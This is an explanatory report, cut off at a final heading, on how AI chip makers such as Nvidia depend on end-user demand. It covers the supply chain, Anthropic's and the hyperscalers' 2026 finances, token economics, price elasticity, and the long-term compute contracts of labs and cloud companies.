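# How AI chip makers depend on end-user demand for AI training and inference

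## The chain from AI users to chip makers

AI chips are processors for training and running artificial intelligence models. Their makers sell few of them to the people and businesses that use AI. A user pays a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a model. That company rents computers from a cloud company, the cloud company buys chips from a designer such as Nvidia, and the designer pays other firms to manufacture the chips and supply the memory that sits beside them. User demand therefore reaches the hardware makers through several firms, each with its own contracts, forecast and sources of money.

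AI developers use chips for training and inference. To train a model, a developer processes very large amounts of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output improves. The developer pays for this work, and for the experiments around it, before the model earns anything. Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests, so its cost rises and falls with use. Developers measure and price inference in tokens, units of text that are each about three quarters of an English word. A drop in use would immediately reduce the need for inference, whereas training depends on what a developer plans to build next and how much money investors will put in. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much chip sales depend on each, because Nvidia does not report them separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

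### The links

End customers (individuals, businesses and governments) are at the top of the chain. AI labs develop large models and sell access to them, and application companies build products on those models. Below the labs and application companies are two kinds of cloud company. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and internet companies, namely Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, and sometimes Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller and mainly rent out AI chips. Hardware firms make up the rest of the chain.

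| Link | What it sells | To whom | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Use of their models | End customers and application companies | A price per token, or a subscription |
| Application companies (Cognition) | Software that runs on AI models | Businesses and individuals | Subscriptions or usage fees |
| Hyperscalers and neoclouds | Computing for rent | AI labs and other businesses | By the hour, or under contracts that run for years |
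| Chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom) | AI chips, and increasingly whole racks of servers | Cloud companies, server makers, some large firms | Purchase orders, often well ahead of delivery |
| Foundries (TSMC) | Manufacture of chips to a designer's plans | Chip designers | Orders for set quantities, months ahead |
| Memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | Fast memory that feeds the processor | Chip designers | Supply agreements for set volumes |
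| Equipment makers (ASML) | Machines for making chips | Foundries and memory makers | Orders for single machines, often a year or more ahead |

Two accounting terms help explain the middle of this chain. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as servers and data centres. The buyer pays at the start but spreads the cost in its accounts over the years of use. Backlog is revenue from signed contracts for goods or services the seller has not yet delivered, which companies report as "remaining performance obligations". If a lab signs a five-year, $10 billion contract with a cloud company, the cloud company's backlog rises by $10 billion at signing and then shrinks as it supplies the computing.

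AI users are bound by the loosest terms in the chain. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from the tokens its customers consume and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, described this income in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". A business that pays by the token can use fewer tokens next month without breaking any agreement. The effect on Anthropic's revenue depends on which customers cut back. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, counts more than 11,900 customers that each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026. Together they supplied 74% of its revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

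Application companies collect money from users and spend some of it on using AI models. They can be large businesses. Cognition, which sells AI agents that write software, had revenue of around $900 million a year in September 2026, according to a briefing that accompanied The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

The terms between the labs and the firms that supply their computing vary widely. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter capefearadvisors, lists an agreement under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity until May 2029, though either side can leave on ninety days' notice. It also lists a twenty-year lease at a campus in Kentucky. Commitments further down the chain, towards the chip makers, tend to be long. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala,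 2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November that the company's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Nvidia's commitments had by then reached $390 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). The hardware makers have therefore planned years ahead, although users can change their minds within weeks.

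Most of the big companies occupy more than one place in the chain. Alphabet develops the Gemini models, rents out computers, designs its own AI chips (the TPU, with Broadcom's help) and now sells TPU systems to others. Amazon has its own chip, Trainium, and Microsoft and Meta design chips too. Nvidia's largest customers are therefore also its competitors, and its sales depend less closely on AI use. Anthropic's models, for example, run on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's chips, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. If Anthropic's business doubled, some of the extra hardware spending would go to Nvidia and some to Broadcom and the other firms that help make the cloud companies' own chips. The foundries are better placed because TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia and many of its rivals.

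### The third quarter of 2026

Company accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show the size of several links in the chain at roughly the same time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported Anthropic's revenue from its filing for a stock-market listing. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gave its computing bill. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up what the four big hyperscalers spent. Nvidia published its own total, and the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, took the split by customer group from Nvidia's commentary on the results.

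| Measure | Quarter to | Amount | Growth on a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: revenue | 30 September | $17.0 billion | 1,127% | Nolan; MarketWatch |
| Anthropic: computing and infrastructure costs | 30 September | $9.9 billion | 382% | 吕 |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta: capex | 30 September | over $210 billion | 84% | Fitzgerald |
| Nvidia: data-centre revenue | 25 October | $107.6 billion | 110% | Nvidia |
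| of which hyperscale | 25 October | $60.1 billion | 71% | Tunguz |
| of which AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | 25 October | $47.5 billion | 195% | Tunguz |

Nvidia's quarter, which it labels the third quarter of fiscal 2027, closed 25 days after the others. Its data-centre sales grew 21% in three months. At that pace, the later close accounts for roughly $5 billion of the $107.6 billion, which is too little to alter any comparison below.

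Much of this capex was not spent on AI chips. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the quarter, of which its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or about 65%. The rest went to Amazon's other businesses, including retail and delivery. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion, mostly on technical infrastructure, but about 35% of that infrastructure money went into data centres rather than servers and networking equipment. Meta spent $34.9 billion, which leaves a little over $45 billion for Microsoft. Nvidia's hyperscale revenue is about 29% of the four companies' capex, though this ratio is approximate because Nvidia's hyperscale group may not consist of exactly these four.

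Tunguz uses "neoclouds" as shorthand for Nvidia's second customer group, but Nvidia's own name for it also covers industrial companies and other businesses that buy AI systems for themselves. The group made up 44% of data-centre revenue in the quarter. Its share had been 45% three months earlier, when it brought in $40.3 billion and the hyperscalers $48.7 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Revenue from both groups grew between the two quarters, with the hyperscalers growing somewhat faster. These figures don't identify who ends up using the chips. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google and also has an agreement with CoreWeave, so a cut in its spending could reduce Nvidia's sales to both customer groups at once.

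### Why chip sales exceed the labs' revenue

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was more than six times Anthropic's revenue. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival, had earned twice as much as Anthropic, the two labs together would have taken in $51 billion, less than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The labs also do not spend all their revenue on computing. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on it, or 58% of its revenue, and part of that paid for chips that Nvidia does not make.

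Some of the remaining chips do work for the hyperscalers themselves, in search, advertising and office software, where the revenue never passes through an AI lab. Meta is the clearest case, as its main business is advertising. Other chips go to businesses that run AI on their own premises, or to cloud companies that rent them to such businesses. A large part of the spending, though, depends on revenue that companies have not yet earned. Meta told investors that its Muse models currently take a lot of compute to run, and that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make them profitable once their revenue has grown. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years, and is buying equipment now to supply that growth. The hyperscalers can afford to spend ahead of demand because they have large, profitable older businesses,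 although the spending has greatly reduced their cash.

The gap between chip sales and lab revenue does not by itself prove that the industry has bought too much, because it compares the full price of chips that last for years with three months of payments from their users. Alphabet generally expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years. If Nvidia's customers spread their $107.6 billion over the same period, the charge would be about $4.5 billion a quarter, before power, buildings, staff and interest. Each further quarter of buying at this rate would add the same charge, so a year's purchases would cost their owners about $18 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic's entire third-quarter revenue. The purchases make sense only if use of AI keeps growing for several years, which exposes chip makers to any change in their customers' expectations, even while use is still rising.

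### Counting the same dollar twice

Adding up the figures in the table would greatly overstate the size of the AI business, because one payment from a user counts as revenue again at each link it passes through.

Suppose that users pay a lab $100. If the lab spends 58% of its revenue on computing, as Anthropic did, $58 goes to a cloud company. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that the cloud company spends $30 of this on chips. Nvidia's gross margin (the share of sales left after the direct cost of the product) was 74.8% in the quarter, so a designer with similar margins would pass on about $7.50 to its foundry, memory makers and other suppliers. The four sets of sales add up to $100 + $58 + $30 + $7.50 = $195.50, although users have spent only $100. Economists avoid the error by counting value added, which is what each link receives minus what it pays to the link below:

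$42 + $28 + $22.50 + $7.50 = $100

The lab keeps $42, the cloud company $28, the chip designer $22.50 and the suppliers $7.50.

The real figures overlap in the same way. Hyperscaler capex of $210 billion and Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion add up to $317.6 billion, but both include the $60.1 billion that Nvidia received from hyperscalers. Counting it only once leaves about $257 billion. Adding Anthropic's $17 billion would create another overlap, since some of that money went to Amazon and Google as rent and helped pay for their equipment.

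Long-term contracts overlap as well. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure. When the supplier is a cloud company, Anthropic's commitment becomes part of that company's backlog. The backlog gives the cloud company a reason to order chips, and those orders give Nvidia a reason to make commitments to its own suppliers. The lab's commitments, the cloud company's backlog and the chip designer's order book therefore depend largely on one forecast of what users will pay, though an investor might take them for three separate signs of strong demand.

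The $100 total also depends on every link spending its share in the same period in which users pay it. That is far from true during fast expansion, when cloud companies buy equipment years before it has earned back its price and cover the difference with profits from their other businesses, loans and money from shareholders. Chip makers' revenue in the third quarter of 2026 therefore included a great deal of money that AI users had not yet paid.

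## How AI use turns into demand for chips

Of everything AI labs do with chips, inference ties chip makers most directly to AI users, because every request takes up time on a chip. A lab can estimate how many chips its users need from three quantities:

chips needed = tokens per second ÷ (tokens per second per chip × average utilisation)

Tokens per second is the amount of text the models process each second to serve users' requests. Tokens per second per chip is the speed of one chip at full load, and average utilisation is the share of that full load the chip carries over a day or a month. Utilisation stays well below 100% because a lab needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and many of them are lightly used at night.

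Suppose, purely for illustration, that a lab processes a trillion tokens a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this comes to about 11.6 million tokens a second. If one chip can process 5,000 tokens a second and runs at 40% utilisation, it handles 2,000 a second on average, and the lab needs about 5,800 chips. At full load they could process 29 million tokens a second, two and a half times the average. Changing one or two of the numbers has large effects:

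| Change to the example | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| None | 5,800 |
| Utilisation rises from 40% to 60% | 3,900 |
| Each chip becomes twice as fast | 2,900 |
| Users need five times as many tokens | 28,900 |
| Five times as many tokens, and chips twice as fast | 14,500 |

Chip makers earn money by selling new chips, so their sales follow growth in the number of chips in service more than the number itself. Economists call this the accelerator principle.

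### What moves the numbers

Agents have greatly increased the number of tokens that models process. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, and it may call the model repeatedly as it reads a company's code, edits files, runs tests and checks its own work. Sacra points out that a customer's spending can therefore grow even if its number of users does not. In September 2026 Anthropic described a search of biological datasets in which about 950 agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours, or about 220,000 tokens (roughly 165,000 words) each. Many models also now write out their reasoning before they answer, which adds more tokens.

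Chips process some kinds of token faster than others. A chip can read a prompt in one pass, but it has to write an answer one token at a time. It can skip most of the work on text that the system has already processed and stored, which providers call cached tokens. Prices give a rough idea of the difference. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that an answer token typically cost three times as much as a prompt token on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. For Anthropic's current models, the ratio is five. If chip time follows that ratio, a trillion tokens split evenly between prompts and answers take more than twice as much chip time as a trillion that are nine-tenths prompt. The choice of model also matters. Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Fable 5.1 as for its smaller Sonnet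 5.5.

Labs get more output from each chip by batching, or processing many users' requests at once. Larger batches produce more tokens per second but make each user wait longer, which limits batch size for live chat and coding tools. Work without a deadline can run in large batches at quiet times of day, which also raises utilisation. Anthropic sells this kind of processing at a discount.

Each chip can do more work as hardware and software improve. Meta forecasts a more than tenfold gain in cost efficiency for its Muse models. If all of that gain came from faster processing, Meta would need less than a tenth as many chips for the same amount of use, and more than ten times as many tokens to keep the same number of chips busy.

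Users take part of these gains as better models instead of cheaper tokens. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, had fallen by a factor of about a thousand in two years. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid barely changed during 2025, because they kept moving to more capable models. It stayed near $1 per million prompt tokens and between $2 and $4 per million answer tokens.

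### Whether cheaper tokens mean fewer chips

If engineers halve the chip time needed for each token, the same work needs half as many chips. But if the price per token also falls, people will probably use more tokens. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price. With an elasticity of 0.5 (ignoring the minus sign, as economists often do), a 10% price cut raises use by about 5%.

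Let *a* be the chip time per token, and suppose that labs pass on every saving, so that the price moves in proportion to *a*. With a constant elasticity ε, the number of tokens is proportional to a^(−ε). Total chip time is the time per token multiplied by the number of tokens:

total chip time ∝ a × a^(−ε) = a^(1−ε)

When *a* falls, total chip time rises only if ε is greater than one. Halving *a* cuts it by 29% at an elasticity of 0.5, leaves it unchanged at 1, and raises it by 41% at 1.5. The last case is an example of Jevons' paradox, named after the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

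Labs may also keep part of the saving. If the price falls by only θ% for each 1% fall in chip time, the exponent becomes 1 − θε, and chip demand rises only when θε exceeds one. At θ = 0.5, the elasticity must be above two. Demirer and colleagues found that owners of closed models, which customers can use only through the owner or its partners, rarely changed their prices. Weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models and in 10.5% for open ones, which anyone can download and run. For example, Anthropic charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

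When a lab cuts prices by accepting less profit per token, the chip time per token stays the same, so any extra use increases the need for chips. But if the elasticity of demand is below one, the lab's revenue falls. Chip makers would then have more demand from customers with less money.

To measure elasticity, Demirer and colleagues compared companies that offered the same open model at different prices, as often happens. Using 32,539 daily observations, they related the tokens each company processed per day to its price, controlling for its speed, response delay and maximum prompt length. A simple comparison across all models gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is too low because better models tend to have both higher prices and more users. Comparing companies that sold the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. Their preferred version, which also removed lasting differences between sellers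 and daily changes shared by all sellers of a model, gave 1.11.

An elasticity of 1.11 would be just enough for Jevons' paradox. If the chip time needed per token fell tenfold and users got the full saving through lower prices, total chip time would rise by about 29%. But the standard error is 0.22, so the data are compatible with an elasticity from about 0.7 to 1.5. More importantly, some of the extra tokens at a cheaper seller came from its rivals and added nothing to the total. The researchers therefore believe that the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller and that a short-run Jevons effect is unlikely. They also note that OpenRouter's software sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, which makes users look more sensitive to price than they are. They leave open the possibility of a larger effect over several years, as firms find new uses for cheap models.

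The evidence from 2026 is less direct. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a version of the work in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* and again reported a roughly thousandfold fall in the price of a given level of intelligence. Galileo Research (2026) summarises a paper by Zhang and Zhang, who argue that demand is "super-elastic" because firms respond to cheaper inference by redesigning their products to use more computing per task. Such redesign would take time, which could explain why a day-to-day comparison of prices misses it, but their result comes from a mathematical model, not from observed purchases. According to Sacra, price cuts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but total revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, told Morningstar that Anthropic can increase revenue despite falling prices if use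 of Claude grows faster than the price per token declines. That has happened so far, although much of the growth came from new customers and better models and would have happened at the old prices too.

### The DeepSeek sell-off

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. DeepSeek had also said that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Many investors concluded that labs would need far fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was among those who replied with Jevons' paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total demand for it.

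Nvidia's data-centre revenue kept rising, from $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the sell-off to about $51 billion in the quarter to October 2025 and $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. The investors who sold because they expected chip orders to shrink were wrong about the following seven quarters.

This does not prove that the elasticity is above one. Over the same period, labs released much better models, agents became a large business, and the hyperscalers spent far ahead of their revenue. Any of these would have raised chip sales even if the price of a token had not changed. DeepSeek's cheap training run is also a separate matter from cheap inference, because a lab that gets more from each dollar of training may well train a larger model with the same budget.

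On OpenRouter, DeepSeek's share of tokens peaked at 20% in mid-2025, and the share of all open models rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August before falling back to 25% by December. Customers clearly switched from expensive models to these cheaper ones. But Demirer and colleagues found that the release of a major model rarely changed the trend in total token use. The only clear exception was Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from Elon Musk's xAI. Total use was growing quickly with or without a new release, which fits a gradual spread of AI into more work better than a sudden response to lower prices.

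### Customers who resist the bill

By mid-2026 some businesses had begun to question their AI spending. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". An AI consultant told Axios that an unnamed client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The research firm Forrester wrote in *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that some organisations had already pulled back because of the cost.

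Some customers economised by moving to a cheaper model. In June 2026 the trading firm Citadel Securities suggested that users who had become more sensitive to the total bill were choosing cheaper models. It cited a recent fall in an index from the data company Silicon Data that tracks the price and mix of the tokens customers buy. The index also falls when sellers cut their prices, so it does not separate the effect of price cuts from that of customers switching models. Customers had plenty of room to trade down. At the end of 2025, nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on an intelligence index, while the best available model scored above 0.7.

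A customer who switches to a cheaper model usually needs less chip time for the same number of tokens, so token counts can keep rising while demand for chips grows more slowly. Moving from a closed model to an open one still uses chips, but they may belong to a different cloud company.

Anthropic's revenue kept growing despite the complaints. It rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising 144% the quarter before. Without the price cuts, the third-quarter increase would have been about 52%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown.

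### Training and research compute

Labs spend more on developing models than on running them for customers, and they rely on expected revenue and investors' money to do it.

Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus for its stock-market listing, gives the most recent figures. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The $9.7 billion cannot all be computing costs, because Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense for the half-year was $8.945 billion, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). It is probably the whole research budget, including salaries and share awards.

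The total still allows an estimate of the split. Even if all of the $2.4 billion went on computing, $6.5 billion would remain for everything else. Most of that is probably training and research, though some may be other uses, such as the staff's own use of the models. Kahn also reported that the cost of serving customers rose 135% in a year, which puts it at about $1 billion in the first half of 2025.

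| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion | 14 times |
| Cost of serving customers | about $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion | 2.4 times |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 3.8 times |
| Compute for everything else | at least $1.3 billion | at least $6.5 billion | about 5 times |

Anthropic's revenue grew six times as fast as its cost of serving customers, so that cost fell from 88 cents to 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Cheaper computing, better software, fuller use of chips and higher-priced models could all have contributed. Whatever the mix, Anthropic kept much of the benefit as profit on each token, and its revenue growth would have been a very poor guide to its need for inference chips. About four-fifths of the increase in its computing bill was for something other than serving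 customers.

Other labs also lean towards research. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated the split for three companies:

| Company | Period | Research and training | Inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

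The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, come from their stock-market listing documents. The Anthropic figures are based on press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. Anthropic's later filing suggests that the total was about right, since the company's revenue and its ratio of revenue to computing costs imply a bill of around $7.4 billion for 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training and $2 billion on inference in 2024. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models.

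The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public. According to a summary by capefearadvisors, the company had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. It paid close to half of the $34 billion to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Part of that money was Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and did not pay for chips. Even so, the payments to Microsoft were larger than OpenAI's revenue, so investors covered a large part of its computing.

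Anthropic was in the same position in 2025 but no longer is. Tully (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company's revenue per dollar of computing rose from about 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It then fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, when Anthropic bought $5 billion of more expensive short-term computing. Users now pay for Anthropic's research as well as their own requests, so its research spending is more sensitive to a fall in revenue than it was when investors paid most of the bill.

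### What a lab would cut first

When customers use AI less, inference falls automatically, but the larger effect would probably be on research. Suppose customers used Claude 20% less and Anthropic's half-year revenue also fell 20%, or about $3.3 billion. Serving fewer requests would save at most $0.5 billion. Anthropic would have to cover the remainder, at least $2.8 billion, by cutting research, staff or other costs, or by using its cash or raising money from investors. If it cut the whole amount from the $6.5 billion it spends on other computing, that spending would fall by more than 40%.

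A lab has little reason to cut inference by choice. Anthropic brought in almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so turning paying users away would worsen the shortfall. Research brings in no immediate revenue, which makes it the obvious place to save.

Deep cuts to research would soon hurt revenue, however. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*). On OpenRouter, the most popular model usually held its place for only a few months during 2025. A lab that stopped training would therefore lose customers to its rivals within a year. A lab cutting research would be more likely to finish the models closest to release and drop experiments with distant or uncertain benefits. It might also let short-term chip rentals expire, since long-term contracts oblige it to pay for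 most of its other computing capacity.

Anthropic could put off much of this for a while because it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. That would pay for more than three years of computing at the third quarter's rate, although its purchase commitments rise well above that rate. A lab with less cash would have to cut sooner.

Chips can move from research to inference more easily than the other way. To train a large model, a lab spreads one job over thousands of chips that exchange results constantly, so they need to sit close together on very fast connections. A copy of a finished model needs far fewer chips and can work independently of other copies. Chips scattered over many small sites can therefore serve users but cannot easily train a large model, while a training cluster can easily do both. Some companies, such as Cerebras and Groq, have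 built more specialised systems that compete on inference speed.

Labs have invested in making their work run on different makes of chip. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic, which rents several makes, has software that assigns each job to whichever suits it. Anthropic can use this software to run research on idle chips when customer demand falls, and to return those chips to customers when demand rises. If use fell for longer, research could take up much of the spare capacity, but Anthropic would probably still ask its cloud suppliers for less new capacity. Chip makers could therefore lose future orders while the chips already in service looked fully occupied.

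## Contracts between AI labs and cloud companies

How quickly a lab can cut its spending on chips depends on the contracts it has signed, because labs own few of the chips they use. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies pay for the buildings and hardware, and they can raise the money because Anthropic has promised to rent them.

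### Ways to buy computing

The simplest way for a lab to use a chip is to rent it by the hour. The lab can stop at any time, but it pays a high price and may find that no chips are available. To be sure of its supply, a lab can instead reserve chips for a year or more. The hourly price is lower, but the lab pays even when the chips are idle.

The largest contracts often commit the lab to an amount of money instead of a number of machines. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity:

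payment = the larger of (price × use) and the minimum

If a lab promises to spend at least $10 billion in a year but needs only $7 billion of computing, it pays $7 billion for what it used and another $3 billion, called a true-up, to reach the minimum. The computing it used then costs 43% more than the agreed price. Because using less than the minimum saves no money, the lab would probably give the spare chips to its researchers. A lab with a minimum for each year owes a true-up for every year it falls short, but a lab with a single minimum for ten years can spend less for a while and catch up later.

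A lease gives the lab particular chips, or a whole data centre, for a fixed term. Rent usually starts when the owner hands them over, which can be long after signing. Under American accounting rules, a lease appears on the tenant's balance sheet only from that date, so investors have to look for unstarted leases in the notes to the accounts. Anthropic's unstarted leases came to about $451.2 billion by the end of September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) from AIStockWire, an investors' site that keeps a tally of computing contracts. Anthropic can terminate some of these leases, and others depend on the landlord obtaining permits or finance. Some of its power agreements run for twenty years, about four times as long as its chip leases, so Anthropic could still be paying for power at a site years after it stopped renting the chips there.

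Labs also rent computing at short notice when they have reserved too little. Anthropic usually secures computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045*, 2026), but in the third quarter of 2026 it needed more than it had planned for. It bought $5 billion of more expensive short-term computing, which made up about half of its computing bill for the quarter. Its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became an operating loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). The short-term computing was only part of the reason, because the loss also included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

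### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's prospectus and its amendments give the fullest public account of a lab's computing contracts. The table combines terms from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). SpaceXAI is the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
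|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a similar breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a similar breach, or for any block of capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
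| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google and others, for extra TPU capacity | Estimated at $125–150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery, pricing and other conditions |

The first three amounts are minimums, so if Anthropic spends less with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. The SpaceXAI figure is a maximum, because Anthropic can give notice to end the contract once the initial periods are over. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has arrived, which it expects in December 2026. If it gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay less than $19 billion in 2027 and nothing afterwards.

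SpaceXAI can end the contract on the same terms. SpaceX said in its prospectus that it could also use its computing capacity for its own models, such as Grok (quoted in Willison, 2026, when the deal was still worth $1.25 billion a month). Anthropic could therefore lose the capacity at three months' notice in a shortage, when it would be hardest to replace.

Press reports often add minimum and maximum contract values together. Kahn's total of at least $389.9 billion for Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Microsoft adds three minimums from the October prospectus to the $120.5 billion maximum for SpaceXAI, so Anthropic could pay much less. Other totals differ because they cover different contracts. In September, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) carried a Reuters report, based on a confidential draft of the prospectus, of at least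 $518 billion over a decade with six partners.

The widest total is $900.9 billion, in the amendment that Anthropic filed on 10 November. It covers purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and includes contracts that the company signed after September. It leaves out the estimate for extra TPU capacity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the timetable, from which the yearly averages follow:

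| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | about $30 billion |

The first two rows make up the $451.6 billion in costs that Anthropic expects to incur before the end of 2030. Its computing bill in the third quarter was $9.9 billion, or about $39 billion a year, so the contracts imply that it will spend nearly twice as much over the next year and three times as much after that. Cloud companies can order chips based on those increases long before Anthropic's customers ask for the extra capacity.

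### What Anthropic's customers have promised

Anthropic's customers have promised far less. Kahn reported that businesses that pay according to use provided about $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Many of these businesses can leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, less than the $11.6 billion Anthropic took in during the second quarter.

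Anthropic has tried to narrow this gap by offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year deals with fixed minimums. It would then have take-or-pay contracts with its customers as well as its cloud providers, but would earn less per token. So far its customers have raised their spending voluntarily. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in September, which means that its customers of a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much, but they could also reduce that spending quickly.

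A simple comparison sets the $70.7 billion that falls due in the year to September 2027 against Anthropic's third-quarter revenue times four, which is $67.8 billion. Revenue at that rate would not cover the commitments, even if Anthropic had no other costs. But the comparison assumes that revenue stops growing, and modest changes in growth make a large difference:

| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue over the next four quarters | Commitments as a share of revenue |
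|---|---|---|
| −10% | $52.5 billion | 135% |
| 0% | $67.8 billion | 104% |
| 10% | $86.6 billion | 82% |
| 20% | $109.2 billion | 65% |
| 47%, as in the third quarter | $194.6 billion | 36% |

Revenue would have to grow by about 25% a quarter for these payments to stay at 58% of revenue, the share spent on computing in the third quarter.

The comparison also leaves out Anthropic's other costs, which came to about $5.7 billion in the third quarter excluding the donation charges, and any short-term computing it may need beyond what it has contracted for. Some payments, however, will fall due later than planned if suppliers are late. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving behind schedule, and Anthropic owes nothing for capacity it has not received and can cancel. The largest omission is the money Anthropic already holds.

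### How long Anthropic could pay

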